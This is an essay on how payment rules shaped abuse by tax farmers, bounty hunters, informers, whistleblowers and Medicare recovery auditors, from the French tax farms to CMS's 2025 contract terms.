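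In October 1783 the finance minister, d'Ormesson, tried to cancel the company's lease. Holders of its notes immediately demanded 30 million livres, and the farmers warned Louis XVI that his credit would collapse with theirs. Within days the king dismissed d'Ormesson and restored the lease. The revolutionaries abolished the company in 1790 and executed 28 of the farmers in 1794, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

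### Would a longer lease have helped?

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that if every taxpayer went bankrupt the day after a tax farmer's lease ran out, the farmer would hardly suffer. The obvious remedy is a longer lease. Suppose a district yields 100 coins a year when the tax farmer takes only what people owe. In any year he can extract 40 more, but families sell their oxen to pay, and the yield falls by 10 in every later year.

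A tax farmer with a one-year lease gains 40 by squeezing taxpayers and loses nothing. With a ten-year lease, squeezing in the first year gains him 40 but costs him 90 over the remaining nine years, so he holds back. In the seventh year, with only three years left after it, the cost has fallen to 30, less than his gain, and he starts to squeeze. The hope of renewal restrains him less than one might expect, because rivals will bid more for a district he has kept healthy, which raises the rent he must pay to keep it.

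A lease for life has no known last year, but the holder can still lose it. In the same example, if the chance of losing the farm each year is above one in five, the farmer expects to bear less than 40 in future losses, so he squeezes taxpayers from the start. A long lease therefore protects taxpayers only if the farmer trusts the ruler to honor it.

The Ottoman Empire provides the closest thing to a historical test. Its tax farmers had usually held leases of one to three years. In 1695 the government began selling tax farms for life, in exchange for a large initial payment and smaller annual ones. This arrangement was called malikane. Officials hoped that a lifelong holder would take care of the peasants whose harvests he taxed. The initial payments also raised cash during an expensive war.

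Ursinus (2012) finds that the life-term farms apparently helped the treasury balance its budget as long as the empire stayed out of major wars. This is good evidence that the sales raised money, but not that peasants paid less or lived better. The eighteenth century was also a time of recovery and economic growth in the empire (Pamuk, *Institutional Change and the Longevity of the Ottoman Empire*), and growth would have helped the treasury under any kind of lease.

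The longer lease may not have changed much for taxpayers, for two reasons. Many holders lived in Istanbul and sublet their tax farms for short terms, so the collector in the village might have had as short a time horizon as before. Holders also could not fully rely on their own leases. Balla and Johnson (2009), in *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France*, argue that Ottoman tax farmers, unlike French ones, could not organize to make the ruler keep his agreements, and that for much of the century neither side kept them. Peasants could take a grievance to a local judge or petition the sultan. The government announced an end to tax farming in 1839 and sent out salaried collectors, but brought the tax farmers back within a few years when revenue fell short.

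French leases, too, were often shorter in practice than on paper. According to Johnson and Koyama, only a third of those signed between 1598 and 1655 ran their full term, because the crown kept breaking them. A tax farmer who expected this would have behaved as though his lease were short.

The Dutch Republic fits Smith's argument poorly. Most tax farms in Holland lasted six months or a year, which should have encouraged the worst stripping of the tax base. Yet the provinces borrowed large sums at low interest on the strength of these taxes, and lenders would probably not have offered such terms if the farmers had been destroying the tax base. The farms were small, bidders competed openly, and representatives of other cities watched for fraud. A farmer collecting a fixed rate on beer or salt also has less opportunity to invent charges than one who bills a whole city. Dutch taxpayers still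 resented the farmers enough to riot in 1748, which ended the system in Holland.

Short leases do give a farmer a reason to strip the tax base, but supervision seems to have mattered more than lease length. Augustus's reforms worked through records and inspectors, and lease length plays no part in Gutiérrez and Martínez-Esteller's account of them. Officials with short horizons behaved just as badly as farmers with short leases. Sulla, for example, took five years' taxes at once. Even a secure lease for life would only stop a farmer from taking so much that next year's takings suffered. The economist Mancur Olson made this point about bandits, arguing that one who settles down has reason to leave his victims enough to go on producing but still robs them.

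### Why states farmed taxes and why they stopped

The sociologist Edgar Kiser developed an explanation based on the cost of monitoring collectors. *Tax Collection in History* (2007), by the economists Metin Coşgel and Thomas Miceli, models a government that picks whichever contract leaves it the most net revenue. If it pays wages, it has to make sure its officials work and don't steal. If it pays a share, it has to know how much they collected. If it charges a fixed rent, it only has to count the rent. The model therefore predicts that governments will farm taxes when they can't monitor collection well, and move to shares or wages as their monitoring improves.

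Rome fits well, since percentage contracts appeared there once officials had censuses to check them against. Long before that, in 167 BC, the Senate stopped working the mines of newly conquered Macedonia because it expected anyone who leased them either to plunder the subjects or to cheat the treasury, according to Theodor Mommsen's history of Rome, reproduced by Ellopos.

Johnson and Koyama argue that England and France gave up competitive auctions, which had served them well, and handed their taxes to a single syndicate to get more credit. Monitoring costs do not explain the change. A king who borrows from one of many small tax farmers can refuse to repay and lease the farm to somebody else, so small farmers lend little. If one syndicate runs everything, a king who defaults on its loans must collect the taxes himself. Suppose the syndicate brings him 90 a year and his own officials could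 manage only 60. Defaulting then costs him 30 a year, which gives him a reason to repay. Between 1614 and 1656, loans through the French farms ranged from about half to 1.3 times the value of the leases. Holland and Spain, which could borrow elsewhere, kept their auctions.

The same reasoning suggests how the arrangement ended. Without competing bids to reveal what collection cost, the crown had more reason to simplify the taxes and standardize weights, measures and laws. Once its own officials could raise 85 instead of 60, a default cost it only 5 a year, and the syndicate could no longer lend safely. England, already the more uniform country, reached this point sooner. The timing does not fit perfectly, because the crown took over the customs in 1671, more than twenty years before the Bank of England gave it a dependable lender. A Lord Treasurer in the 1670s also wanted to return to farming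 for the loans.

White (2004), in *From privatized to government-administered tax collection*, combines the two explanations, attributing France's late change to government collection to the difficulty of monitoring employees and of borrowing cheaply. He also notes that the farmers earned high returns while bearing the risk of fluctuating revenue. *Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (2005) also relies on monitoring costs and the risk of default, but it treats the auction as a source of waste, whereas Johnson and Koyama consider it the farm's great strength.

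Smith thought the farmers' profit was wasted. He argued that a government could set up the same administration and keep the profit, and that because few people had the capital and knowledge to bid, they would collude to hold the rent down. His moral objection was that farmers have no sympathy for taxpayers and never find the penalties for evasion too harsh. The credit explanation answers part of the fiscal complaint, since the English crown knowingly accepted a lower rent in return for loans. Elizabeth's experience answers another part, because a government whose officials take bribes doesn't save the farmer's profit. Neither answers the moral objection, because in the models of monitoring and credit, harm to taxpayers matters to the ruler only if it reduces his revenue.

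Historians cannot settle how common that harm was. A city that won a lawsuit might put up a statue, but a household that paid the right amount, or overpaid and kept quiet, usually left no record. Wang found no record of how much tax the contracts for Asia specified, so nobody can calculate what share of the farmers' demands was wrong. Salaried collection is also hard to judge, because an official who overcharged people may have left fewer records than a hated private company.

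The effects of ending tax farming also can't be cleanly separated from those of the other changes that came with it. Pamuk, in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective*, finds that the empire's central revenue was barely higher in the 1780s than in the 1560s, then grew more than fifteenfold by the First World War. Historians long saw tax farming as a sign of a backward state, though Ozbek says this view is now changing. A government that can replace tax farmers with salaried staff can usually also count its people, hear their appeals and borrow at lower rates. Any of these could reduce abuse, so isolating the effect of collectors' pay requires a study that changes their pay and leaves the rest of the government alone, as a modern trial in Punjab did.

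## Bounties, informers and commissioned collectors

Bounties and commissions cover narrower tasks than tax farms did, such as killing a rat or reporting a smuggler. That makes it easier to trace how a payment rule led to a particular abuse.

### Paying for tails

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and set out to kill the city's rats, many of which lived in the new sewers under the French quarter. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed the campaign from a file in the French colonial archives. Officials first paid teams of Vietnamese workers to go into the sewers. They killed 20,112 rats on June 21 alone, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*. The rats kept coming, so the administration offered anyone one cent per tail. Asking only for tails spared officials from disposing of the carcasses.

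A tail shows that someone caught a rat, but the rat may still be alive. By Vann's account, officials began seeing live rats without tails because catchers were letting them go to breed. Officials canceled the bounty after learning that people were also smuggling rats in from the countryside and raising them on the outskirts of the city. This was a case of manufactured recovery. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann called it a story of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful."

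The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Vann and Clarke's 2018 book, which tells the story partly as a comic, also reprints colonial reports, newspaper pieces and a settler's memoir. The surviving records are disorganized and have gaps, and nobody can work out what share of the tails came from farmed rats. Most of the original writers were French, and it was more comfortable for them to blame the campaign's failure on cheating by the Vietnamese than on a bad plan.

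Economists more often illustrate this failure with a story about cobras in Delhi, which has weaker evidence behind it than the Hanoi case. The British supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and when the British canceled the scheme, the breeders released the snakes. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after the story in 2001. A column in The Week, *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), found little historical support for it.

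The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, searched newspapers and government archives for the story's origin and published the results in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The Madras government did begin paying a bounty in 1872, at two annas (an eighth of a rupee) for each venomous snake. Claims rose from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 in March 1873, and the government then halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper that year mentioned an allegation that people were breeding snakes, but doubted it because there were so many wild ones in the countryside.

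In 1877 officials in Bombay argued against higher rewards because they expected the increase to encourage snake breeding, though they cited no case of it. Ten years later they asked the Bombay Natural History Society about it, and the society called breeding in captivity "highly improbable". It suggested that the rumor arose because some people gathered wild eggs, waited for them to hatch, and claimed the reward if the young were venomous.

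The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, and none of the schemes it describes in detail was in Delhi. The group would like people to stop telling the story, and some records may not have survived. Still, the Indian documents contain only suspicions, unlike the Hanoi file, which describes rat farms.

### More tails and more pigs

In June 2007, Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, set out to eradicate its wild pigs by offering hunters $25 per tail. It raised the bounty to $40 in January 2008 after hunters complained about the cost of fuel. Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017), in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, could check the result because they were already photographing the base's pigs for other research. They compared two areas of about 36 square kilometers each. Only hunters in the southern area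 could use bait and traps and hunt at night.

| | Southern area | Northern area |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs killed for the bounty | 78 | 12 |
| Pigs per square kilometer, first survey | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| Pigs per square kilometer, last survey | 3.52 | 1.95 |
| Young per adult female, first survey | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Young per adult female, last survey | 3.38 | 2.91 |

Across the base, hunters handed in 1,138 tails in nine months. The army spent $57,296 on bounties, bait and traps, or about $50 per pig, and the number of pigs went up. The increase exceeded the margin of error in the southern area but not in the northern area.

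Ditchkoff and colleagues report no fraud or pig farming, so this case differs from Hanoi's. They suspect that the program helped feed the pigs. Participants spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of cafeteria waste as bait outside the northern area. That year, a drought was also easing and the oaks dropped an unusually heavy crop of acorns. Hunters also seem to have preferred large males, which made up 45% of the kills in the southern area. The program paid $25 per tail for either sex, although killing males does little to slow population growth when a few males can father most of the young.

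The army also paid bounties for pigs that hunters would have killed anyway. Hunters had killed an average of 939 a year before the bounty began. At that rate, they would have killed about 700 of the 1,138 in those nine months without it, so each additional pig cost the army about $132 instead of $50. The true cost may be higher, because the nine months included deer season, when hunters shoot many pigs.

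The study cannot show that the bounty made the pigs multiply, because nobody ran the same surveys on a similar base without a bounty. The southern herd had also been much denser in 2006, at 2.74 pigs per square kilometer, so part of the growth may have been a recovery. The cameras do show that the tail count and the number of pigs can rise together, so the base could have reported a success if it had counted only tails.

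### Half of what the Treasury was already owed

The baseline problem, a side effect at Fort Benning, was the central charge against John D. Sanborn. Sanborn was a Massachusetts political operator who collected overdue federal taxes in the 1870s for half of the proceeds. Tax Notes' *The Unhappy History of Private Tax Collection* (2004) traces the affair through congressional records. An 1872 law let the government hire up to three people to help its officers discover and collect money it was owed. The first two contractors brought in $5,000 over two years, while Sanborn brought in $427,000.

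He began with 39 distillers and liquor dealers suspected of evading the whiskey tax, and congressional investigators later credited him with helping to secure indictments. The Treasury then let him add names to his contract. He added 760 people said to owe income or estate taxes, then about 2,000 more, and then 592 railroad companies in July 1873. Two government employees had given him a list of 150 railroads with unpaid taxes. He took the rest from a published guide to the industry, so his list included nearly every railroad in the country.

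The contract made this sensible. Once a name was on the list, Sanborn was entitled to half of whatever that taxpayer later paid, even if a government officer did the collecting. Adding a name cost him almost nothing, and he lost nothing if the company owed no tax. The rules required him to describe each debt and the evidence for it, but the Treasury accepted his lists without those details. Field officers complained that he was claiming taxes they were already pursuing.

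The House Ways and Means Committee investigated in 1874 and concluded that most or all of the $427,000 would have reached the Treasury without him. The tax bureau already knew about many of the debts, and some were in public records. The committee wrote that these taxes "should and would have been collected" by the bureau's own agents in the course of their work.

A government gains from paying a commission only if the share of the money that would otherwise have been lost is larger than the commission rate. Sanborn's rate was 50%. If a tenth of the $427,000 he collected would otherwise have been lost, the Treasury gained $42,700 from his work and owed him $213,500 for it. At a Medicare auditor's 12.5% fee, the government breaks even if one dollar in eight would otherwise have been lost.

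The committee did not measure how much of the money would have gone uncollected without Sanborn. It relied partly on the bureau's officers, who resented him and had reason to insist that they would have collected the taxes themselves. One congressman asked why, in that case, they had let the taxes go unpaid for years. But it takes no expert judgment to see that Sanborn discovered nothing by listing railroads, because he copied the list from a directory. Congress repealed the law, and the Treasury secretary left his post. A New York indictment of Sanborn collapsed when officials decided that he had broken no law.

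### Officers who shared the fines

In June 1874 the same Congress abolished a much older kind of commission, the customs moiety ("moiety" means half). Since 1789, the Treasury had kept half of the proceeds whenever an importer paid a fine or forfeited goods for breaking the customs laws. The informer and the senior officers of the port had divided the other half.

The case against Phelps, Dodge & Co., a New York metals importer, turned merchants against the system. In late 1872 a Treasury agent named B. G. Jayne accused the firm of undervaluing some shipments and seized its books. The law allowed the government to claim the full value of any shipment with a false invoice, however small the error. The firm could have lost more than $1 million in court, along with its reputation, so it settled for about $271,000. By contemporary estimates, it had underpaid duties by about $1,600. Jayne and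 the head of the New York customhouse, future president Chester Arthur, each took a share of the settlement.

Phelps, Dodge was rich and well connected but still found it safer to pay than to fight. A smaller importer would have had even less choice. Because firms that settle don't appeal, a collector who uses threats to get settlements can have a reversal rate of zero. Under the moiety system, the officers who decided how hard to press a merchant also profited from pressing him. Police departments that keep the property they seize have the same conflict of interest.

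In *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo explains the repeal as part of American officials' wider move from fees to salaries. He distinguishes fees that people paid some officials for services they wanted, such as processing an application for land, from bounties, which rewarded officials for imposing something people did not want, such as a tax or a prosecution. The fees made officials too obliging. Lawmakers had turned to bounties in the nineteenth century because they wanted tougher enforcement, and bounties produced it.

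In Parrillo's account, the problem with bounties was that they made people less willing to comply voluntarily. A government depends on voluntary compliance because it cannot catch most people who break its rules. A merchant who believes that the customs officer wants to find a violation stops volunteering information and treats every dealing as a contest. Lawmakers came to think that bounties lost more compliance this way than they gained through enforcement, and they accepted less zealous officers in exchange for more trust.

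The formulas for a reversal penalty leave out this cost, which comes from everyone else who hears about a claim. Even a correct claim can cause it if people think the motive was greed. His evidence is strongest on why lawmakers changed the rules. It is harder to establish whether merchants became more honest, partly because the 1874 act also required proof of intent to defraud and made it harder to seize a firm's books. These changes gave importers other reasons to behave differently.

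### Whistleblowers under supervision

The United States still pays informers a share, on a far larger scale. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union army, and strengthened it in 1986. The act lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, anyone who knowingly takes federal money on false grounds, in what is called a qui tam suit. A defendant who loses owes three times the damage plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. If a hospital knowingly overbills Medicare by $1 million, the government can recover $3 million in damages, and the whistleblower's share of that would typically be $450,000 to $900,000.

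The whistleblower's reward is larger than a Medicare auditor's but harder to collect. She must file the suit in secret and serve it only on the government, which has at least 60 days to investigate. The government takes charge of the case if it joins. If it declines, she may continue alone for a larger share, though she or her lawyers usually bear the cost. A court can order her to pay the defendant's legal fees if the suit was clearly frivolous, which works like a reversal penalty. Someone with no stake in the reward examines the claim before any money is paid, as with the bug bounties that software companies pay for reports of security flaws.

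The government can also end a case it declined to join. A federal appeals court upheld one such dismissal on November 13 in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett 2026). Brook Jackson had worked for a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and her suit challenged the integrity of the trials. The government let her proceed alone at first, then stepped in and asked the court to dismiss the suit over her objection. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy, and would be expensive to litigate. Only the first reason concerns whether her claims were valid. The power to dismiss protects defendants from weak claims, but it also lets the government drop valid ones it finds inconvenient.

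The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* list $85.7 billion in settlements and judgments under the act between October 1986 and September 2025, of which $61.0 billion came from whistleblowers' suits. The annual total was the highest on record in fiscal 2025.

| Fiscal 2025 | Settlements and judgments | Whistleblowers' awards |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the government joined or otherwise pursued | $3.05 billion | $286 million |
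| Suits the government declined | $2.29 billion | $44 million |
| Cases without a whistleblower | $1.55 billion | none |
| Total | $6.89 billion | $330 million |

Much of the $2.29 billion from declined suits consists of judgments under appeal, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* by the TAF Coalition, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers. A $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, and a $290 million one against CVS Caremark make up more than four-fifths of the sum, and the government had not yet collected any money from either. Without them, the year's total falls to about $5 billion. The whistleblowers, including the two women who sued Janssen in 2012, haven't been paid for these judgments either, since their awards depend on what the government collects.

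Before 2025, suits that the government declined to join had produced only a tenth of all the money from whistleblowers' cases. Government lawyers may be good at recognizing strong claims, or their investigators and bargaining power may make the claims they join more likely to pay. The totals are consistent with both explanations but exclude suits that failed. Without a count of those, nobody can calculate the precision of whistleblowers' claims or what the unsuccessful ones cost the people they accused. The $85.7 billion total measures recovered value, including money that the government might have found on its own.

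The government also needs enough staff to review the suits. Whistleblowers filed 31 suits in fiscal 1987, 980 in fiscal 2024 and 1,297 in fiscal 2025. Many now come from "data miners", who search public spending data for signs of fraud and may never have worked for the companies they accuse. They have filed more than 45% of the suits since fiscal 2024, according to King & Spalding's *DOJ Announces New Initiative to Prioritize Working with Certain Data Miner Relators*. TAF Coalition thinks the Justice Department attributes the growth to miners who use AI.

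An employee who reports her boss usually has one case to bring and may lose her career over it. A data miner with a good search program can file many suits cheaply, much as Sanborn could pull many names from his directory. But Sanborn got paid for names he never investigated, while a data miner gets nothing until a defendant settles or a court rules. In 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice invited data miners to explain how they validate their findings, and said it would give priority to those with reliable methods.

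Some judges think the Constitution forbids whistleblowers from suing for the United States. Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed one such suit. She reasoned that anyone who prosecutes for the United States is a federal officer, whom the president, a court or a department head must appoint. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed her decision on September 1, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) explains that an officer must hold a continuing position, and the court found that a whistleblower does not. The court sent two other objections back to Mizelle, both about the president's control over how the laws are enforced.

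Every appeals court that has ruled on the constitutionality of whistleblower suits has upheld them, but three Supreme Court justices have signaled doubts. Janssen raised the issue in its appeal, which the Third Circuit heard in March 2026. The court then appointed a mediator, and the case was still pending in mid-October. Cleary Gottlieb expects further challenges, according to its *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*. The power that the government used against Jackson may help the act survive them, because it gives the executive branch the final say over suits it did not start.

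### What a case history can establish

One live rat without a tail is enough to prove that a bounty on tails can pay for rats nobody killed, and Sanborn's list shows step by step how a commission can be paid on money the government would have received anyway. Neither case shows how often this happens. Historians know about both because they embarrassed a government, whereas a bounty that worked would have given nobody a reason to open an inquiry. We therefore can't estimate how often such schemes fail from the share of famous ones that did.

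The Fort Benning evidence is less affected by this problem, since the researchers were counting pigs for other reasons and would have had their figures whatever happened, but it covers only one base over nine months. Ditchkoff and colleagues write that earlier bounty programs often led to fraud or farming when the reward was large enough to outweigh the risk of punishment. That statement doesn't give a rate, and calculating one requires a record of every claim made under a scheme, including those nobody disputed.

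## How Medicare pays its recovery auditors and what they did

Medicare's recovery auditors must log each bill they select in a central database, and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, publishes yearly totals by region and type of bill. CMS has also changed the auditors' terms several times since 2005, so we can compare what it paid for with what the auditors looked for.

### The trial contracts

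The trial began in March 2005 in California, Florida and New York. Accounts differ on whether an auditor kept its fee after losing an appeal. *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting* (2010), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, states that auditors earned fees even on findings later overturned on appeal. The Congressional Research Service also wrote that auditors could keep these fees.

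CMS's *Notice of Award, Contract for Non-MSP Recovery Audit Work* (2005), the California contract, required PRG-Schultz to repay its fee if the hospital won at the first level of appeal, but let it keep the fee if the hospital won only at a later level. Federal Register's *Medicaid Program; Recovery Audit Contractors* (2011) and a CMS table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *RAC Its Big and Getting Bigger* (2008) describe the same rule for the whole trial. GAO and the Congressional Research Service were therefore right only about losses at the later levels.

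The company that processes Medicare's bills in the area hears the first appeal, a separate contractor hears the second, and an administrative law judge hears the third. In the earlier example of a $10,000 claim, suppose that first appeals reverse 20% of wrong claims and later appeals another 30%. Under the trial's rule, an auditor earns $900 on average from a claim it knows to be wrong, compared with $525 if it must refund the fee after a loss at any level.

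The California contract paid the firm a percentage of the money it collected, so the firm earned nothing for finding that Medicare had underpaid a hospital. CMS officials soon announced that they were working on a reward for finding underpayments, according to AAPC's *Audits CMS Ponders Incentives for RACs to Find Underpayments*. By the time CMS published its 2007 status report, the auditors earned fees for finding both overpayments and underpayments. But by late March 2008 they had recovered $992.7 million in overpayments and restored $37.8 million in underpayments, a ratio of about 26 to 1, according to the news brief *CMS issues report on Medicare demonstration* (2008). About 85% of the overpayments came from hospitals' inpatient bills.

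Medicare did little during the trial to stop the errors the auditors were finding. GAO identified 58 types of error that had each led to more than $1 million in improper payments. By the end of the trial, CMS and its bill processors had taken no corrective action on 35 of them, which accounted for $231 million. For seven of those 35, CMS either lacked the information to devise a fix or thought a fix would cost too much. The auditors did not cause the delay, but they could recover more money from every uncorrected type of error the following year.

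### Short hospital stays

The national program began reviewing bills in 2009. Auditors now had to refund their fee if they lost at any level of appeal. Amy Reese, a CMS project officer, said this would encourage them to "stick to clear-cut, black and white issues", according to MDS Alert's *Billing & Compliance News to Use*. But a national contract that the auditor Performant later filed publicly required repayment for reversals "during the period of performance of this contract", so the auditor could keep its fee if an appeal was decided after the contract ended.

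CMS changed several other terms at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of the refund. It cut the maximum age of the bills auditors could review from four years to three. It made auditors employ a medical director and certified coders, and hired another contractor to check samples of their work. During the trial, each auditor had decided whether to limit its requests for medical records, but CMS now set the limits, as *RAC program scheduled for full implementation in 2010* reported.

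The auditors reviewed disputable issues as well as clear-cut ones. In fiscal years 2011 to 2013, they reviewed about 3.1 million hospital bills for inpatient status, meaning whether the hospital should have admitted the patient. Medicare usually pays more for an admission than for treating the same patient as an outpatient, so an auditor who decides that a one-night admission was unnecessary can claim a large sum even if the patient needed the treatment. To decide this, the auditor has to second-guess a doctor's judgment about how long the patient would need hospital care.

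These reviews recovered $6.2 billion, according to *Declaration of George G. Mills* (2018), a sworn statement by the CMS official who oversaw the program. That is an average of about $2,000 per bill reviewed, including bills on which the auditor found nothing wrong. At the 9.0% to 12.5% fees in the first national contracts, an auditor would earn an average of $180 to $250 per review.

Most billing errors are worth much less. According to Mills, more than 95% of the paid bills that contained errors were for under $500. He calculated that an auditor could earn less than $65 from such a bill, too little to cover the cost of reading the medical record and defending the finding. That figure assumes a 13% fee, the lowest average rate for this kind of review at the time. At the highest average rate, 36.34%, a $500 error would bring in $182. Mills had reason to stress how much the auditors depended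 on large bills, because he was responding to hospitals that had sued over delayed appeals and he opposed moving all hospital reviews to other contractors.

A calculation supports his general point. Suppose a review costs $100, the fee is 13%, and a third of reviews find an error, roughly the rate in fiscal 2022. The average error then has to be worth about $2,300 for the auditor to break even. Under these terms, even a careful auditor that isn't greedy has reason to concentrate on expensive bills, because it would lose money on the others.

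CMS had foreseen the problem, and its 2005 contract barred auditors from choosing a bill solely because it was large. But they could choose a large bill if something else also suggested an error, and in inpatient-status reviews a short stay could be that other sign. The rule therefore did little to spread audits across different kinds of bills.

In 2013 CMS moved the inpatient-status reviews to the companies that process its bills. Mills explained that hospitals needed time to adjust to the new two-midnight rule, under which an admission is generally proper if the doctor expects the patient to need hospital care spanning two midnights. In October 2015 CMS moved the reviews again, to organizations that monitor the quality of care.

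The auditors lost most of their business. Inpatient-status reviews had recovered an average of $2.1 billion a year, but in fiscal 2022 the auditors collected only $464.7 million from all kinds of bills. The refund and the ban on choosing bills by size alone had not stopped the auditors from concentrating on short stays, and CMS stopped them only by taking that work away.

From October 2016, CMS also required auditors to review a range of bill types. By fiscal 2022, inpatient bills accounted for 25% of the money collected and outpatient hospital bills for 37%, according to CMS's *Appendices* for that year. But almost 99% of the money still came from reviews in which a person read the medical record. Overpayments found that way averaged $2,679, compared with $165 for those that software found on its own.

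### The current terms

CMS's 2025 statement of work limits what an auditor can review as well as what it can earn. An auditor that wants to review, say, bills for a certain knee brace must first send CMS a proposal that cites the rules it thinks suppliers are breaking, estimates the money at stake, and lists the questions its reviewers will ask of each record. If CMS approves, the auditor posts the topic on its website and waits 14 days before starting. It may propose as many topics as it likes.

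The look-back period is still three years, and auditors still may not choose a bill for its size alone. They need CMS's approval to use artificial intelligence. If software suggests a billing code, a certified coder must make the decision, using the suggestion as a reference.

CMS also limits how many medical records an auditor can request from each hospital, and sets a higher limit for hospitals with a high denial rate. A hospital that bills correctly therefore has fewer requests to answer, which reduces one of the burdens that a metric counting only recovered value leaves out. If CMS counted denials before hospitals had a chance to appeal, an auditor could gain access to more of a hospital's records by denying more of its bills.

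After finding an overpayment, the auditor must give the hospital 30 days to discuss it before Medicare begins to collect. The auditor can invoice for its fee only after the hospital loses at least part of its second-level appeal or lets a deadline to appeal pass. If the hospital wins later, the auditor must repay the fee. This obligation continues for 18 months after active reviews end, which narrows the gap in the older contract. CMS can also take back a fee if it finds that the auditor misapplied the approved guidelines, even if the hospital did not appeal.

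Holding back the fee protects CMS against an auditor that spends the money or goes bankrupt before an appeal ends. The auditor, however, pays its nurses and coders for months before earning anything from their work. Apart from that delay, the terms are the same as an ordinary fee refund, with no extra penalty when an appeal reverses the auditor's decision.

### What the bonuses reward

Under the 2025 terms, CMS pays auditors bonuses on top of the fee for accuracy, for winning first-level appeals, and for reviewing recent bills. An outside contractor judges accuracy by checking a sample of the auditor's decisions each month. The table shows what each bonus is worth to an auditor whose basic fee is 15%.

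| Result | Points added to the fee | Increase in fee income |
|---|---|---|
| One point of accuracy above 95% | 0.2 | 1.3% |
| 100% accuracy | 1.0 | 6.7% |
| One point of appeals upheld above 90% | 0.1 | 0.7% |
| All first-level appeals upheld | 1.0 | 6.7% |
| Bill paid six months to a year earlier | 1.0 | 6.7% |
| Bill paid less than six months earlier | 1.5 | 10% |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 96% earns an auditor as much as collecting about 1.3% more money. An auditor would therefore gain by loosening its standards if that let it collect 2% more and lowered its accuracy by one point. Reviewing a recent bill adds more to the fee on that bill than perfect accuracy would.

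The accuracy bonus is stronger than it looks, though, because each wrong claim lowers the fee rate on all the others. Suppose an auditor has made 10,000 claims averaging $1,000, and 98% of them are correct. At a 15.6% fee, it earns $1,560,000. If it then adds 100 wrong claims of $1,000 each and no hospital appeals them, its accuracy falls to about 97%, which lowers its fee rate. Its income drops by $4,000 even though it has collected $100,000 more. For this auditor, the bonus works like a reversal penalty that doesn't depend on appeals.

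That protection has two limits. The contractor's score counts claims, not dollars, so if the 100 wrong claims were worth $5,000 each, the auditor would still gain about $57,600 overall. Auditors also get no bonus below 95% accuracy, so one at 94% would gain $15,000 from the 100 smaller claims. CMS can respond to poor accuracy by limiting the auditor's record requests, withdrawing approval for a topic, or ending the contract, but it doesn't automatically cut the fee.

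In fiscal 2022 the five regional accuracy scores ranged from 96.79% to 98.91%, so all the auditors would have qualified for the accuracy bonus. The appeals bonus is much harder to earn. First-level reviewers fully upheld the auditors in only about half of the appeals they decided that year. CMS calculates the rate separately for each review topic, so the rates for some topics may have been much higher, but an auditor that raised its rate on a topic from 50% to 70% would still earn no appeals bonus for it.

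CMS counts only first-level appeals toward this bonus. Mills explained that an earlier version of the contract did not tie rewards to judges' decisions because judges must give weight to Medicare's program guidance but can depart from it if they explain why. An auditor can therefore follow CMS's instructions and still lose before a judge, and it shouldn't lose a bonus for obeying its client. But counting only first-level appeals also means that the bonus measures agreement with CMS's policies, and hospitals can call a claim wrong for other reasons too.

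CMS pays a bonus for reviews of recent bills because it thinks they do the most to change how hospitals bill. The bonus gives an auditor with limited staff a reason to choose a new bill over an old one, but it doesn't remove the incentive to let a loss grow. In the earlier example, a software fault overpays a hospital by $10,000 a month. With a 12.5% fee and the bonus, an auditor earns $1,400 if it reports the fault after one month and about $16,500 if it waits a year and recovers all twelve payments. The three-year look-back limits how long an auditor can profitably wait.

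### Seven underpayments

Medicare's trust funds kept $220.7 million of the $464.7 million that the auditors collected in fiscal 2022. The rest went to correcting underpayments, refunding money after successful appeals, paying the auditors, and running the program. The regional figures in CMS's *Appendices* show how unevenly the auditors found overpayments and underpayments.

| Region and auditor | Overpayments collected | Underpayments restored | Restored per $100 collected |
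|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Performant | $86.4 million | $2,986,772 | $3.46 |
| 2, Cotiviti | $100.8 million | $15,610,361 | $15.48 |
| 3, Cotiviti | $67.6 million | $10,827,306 | $16.02 |
| 4, Cotiviti | $137.2 million | $12,516,072 | $9.12 |
| 5, Performant | $72.8 million | $1,838 | a quarter of a cent |

Region 5 covers medical equipment, home health care and hospices across the whole country. Performant collected overpayments there on 84,384 bills and restored underpayments on seven. Its fee also applied to underpayments, but at 15% it would have earned only $276 for the seven.

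Performant restored almost $3 million in underpayments on 6,033 bills in Region 1, so it was able and willing to look for them in some places. This weakens the suspicion that it ignored underpayments because finding them paid badly.

The type of bill explains much of the difference. Outpatient hospital bills accounted for 85.5% of underpayments restored that year, and Region 5 has no such bills. Cotiviti also found almost no underpayments on some kinds of bill. Across the country, the auditors collected about $27 million from skilled nursing facilities and restored less than $8,000 to them. They collected about $10 million from inpatient rehabilitation facilities and restored nothing.

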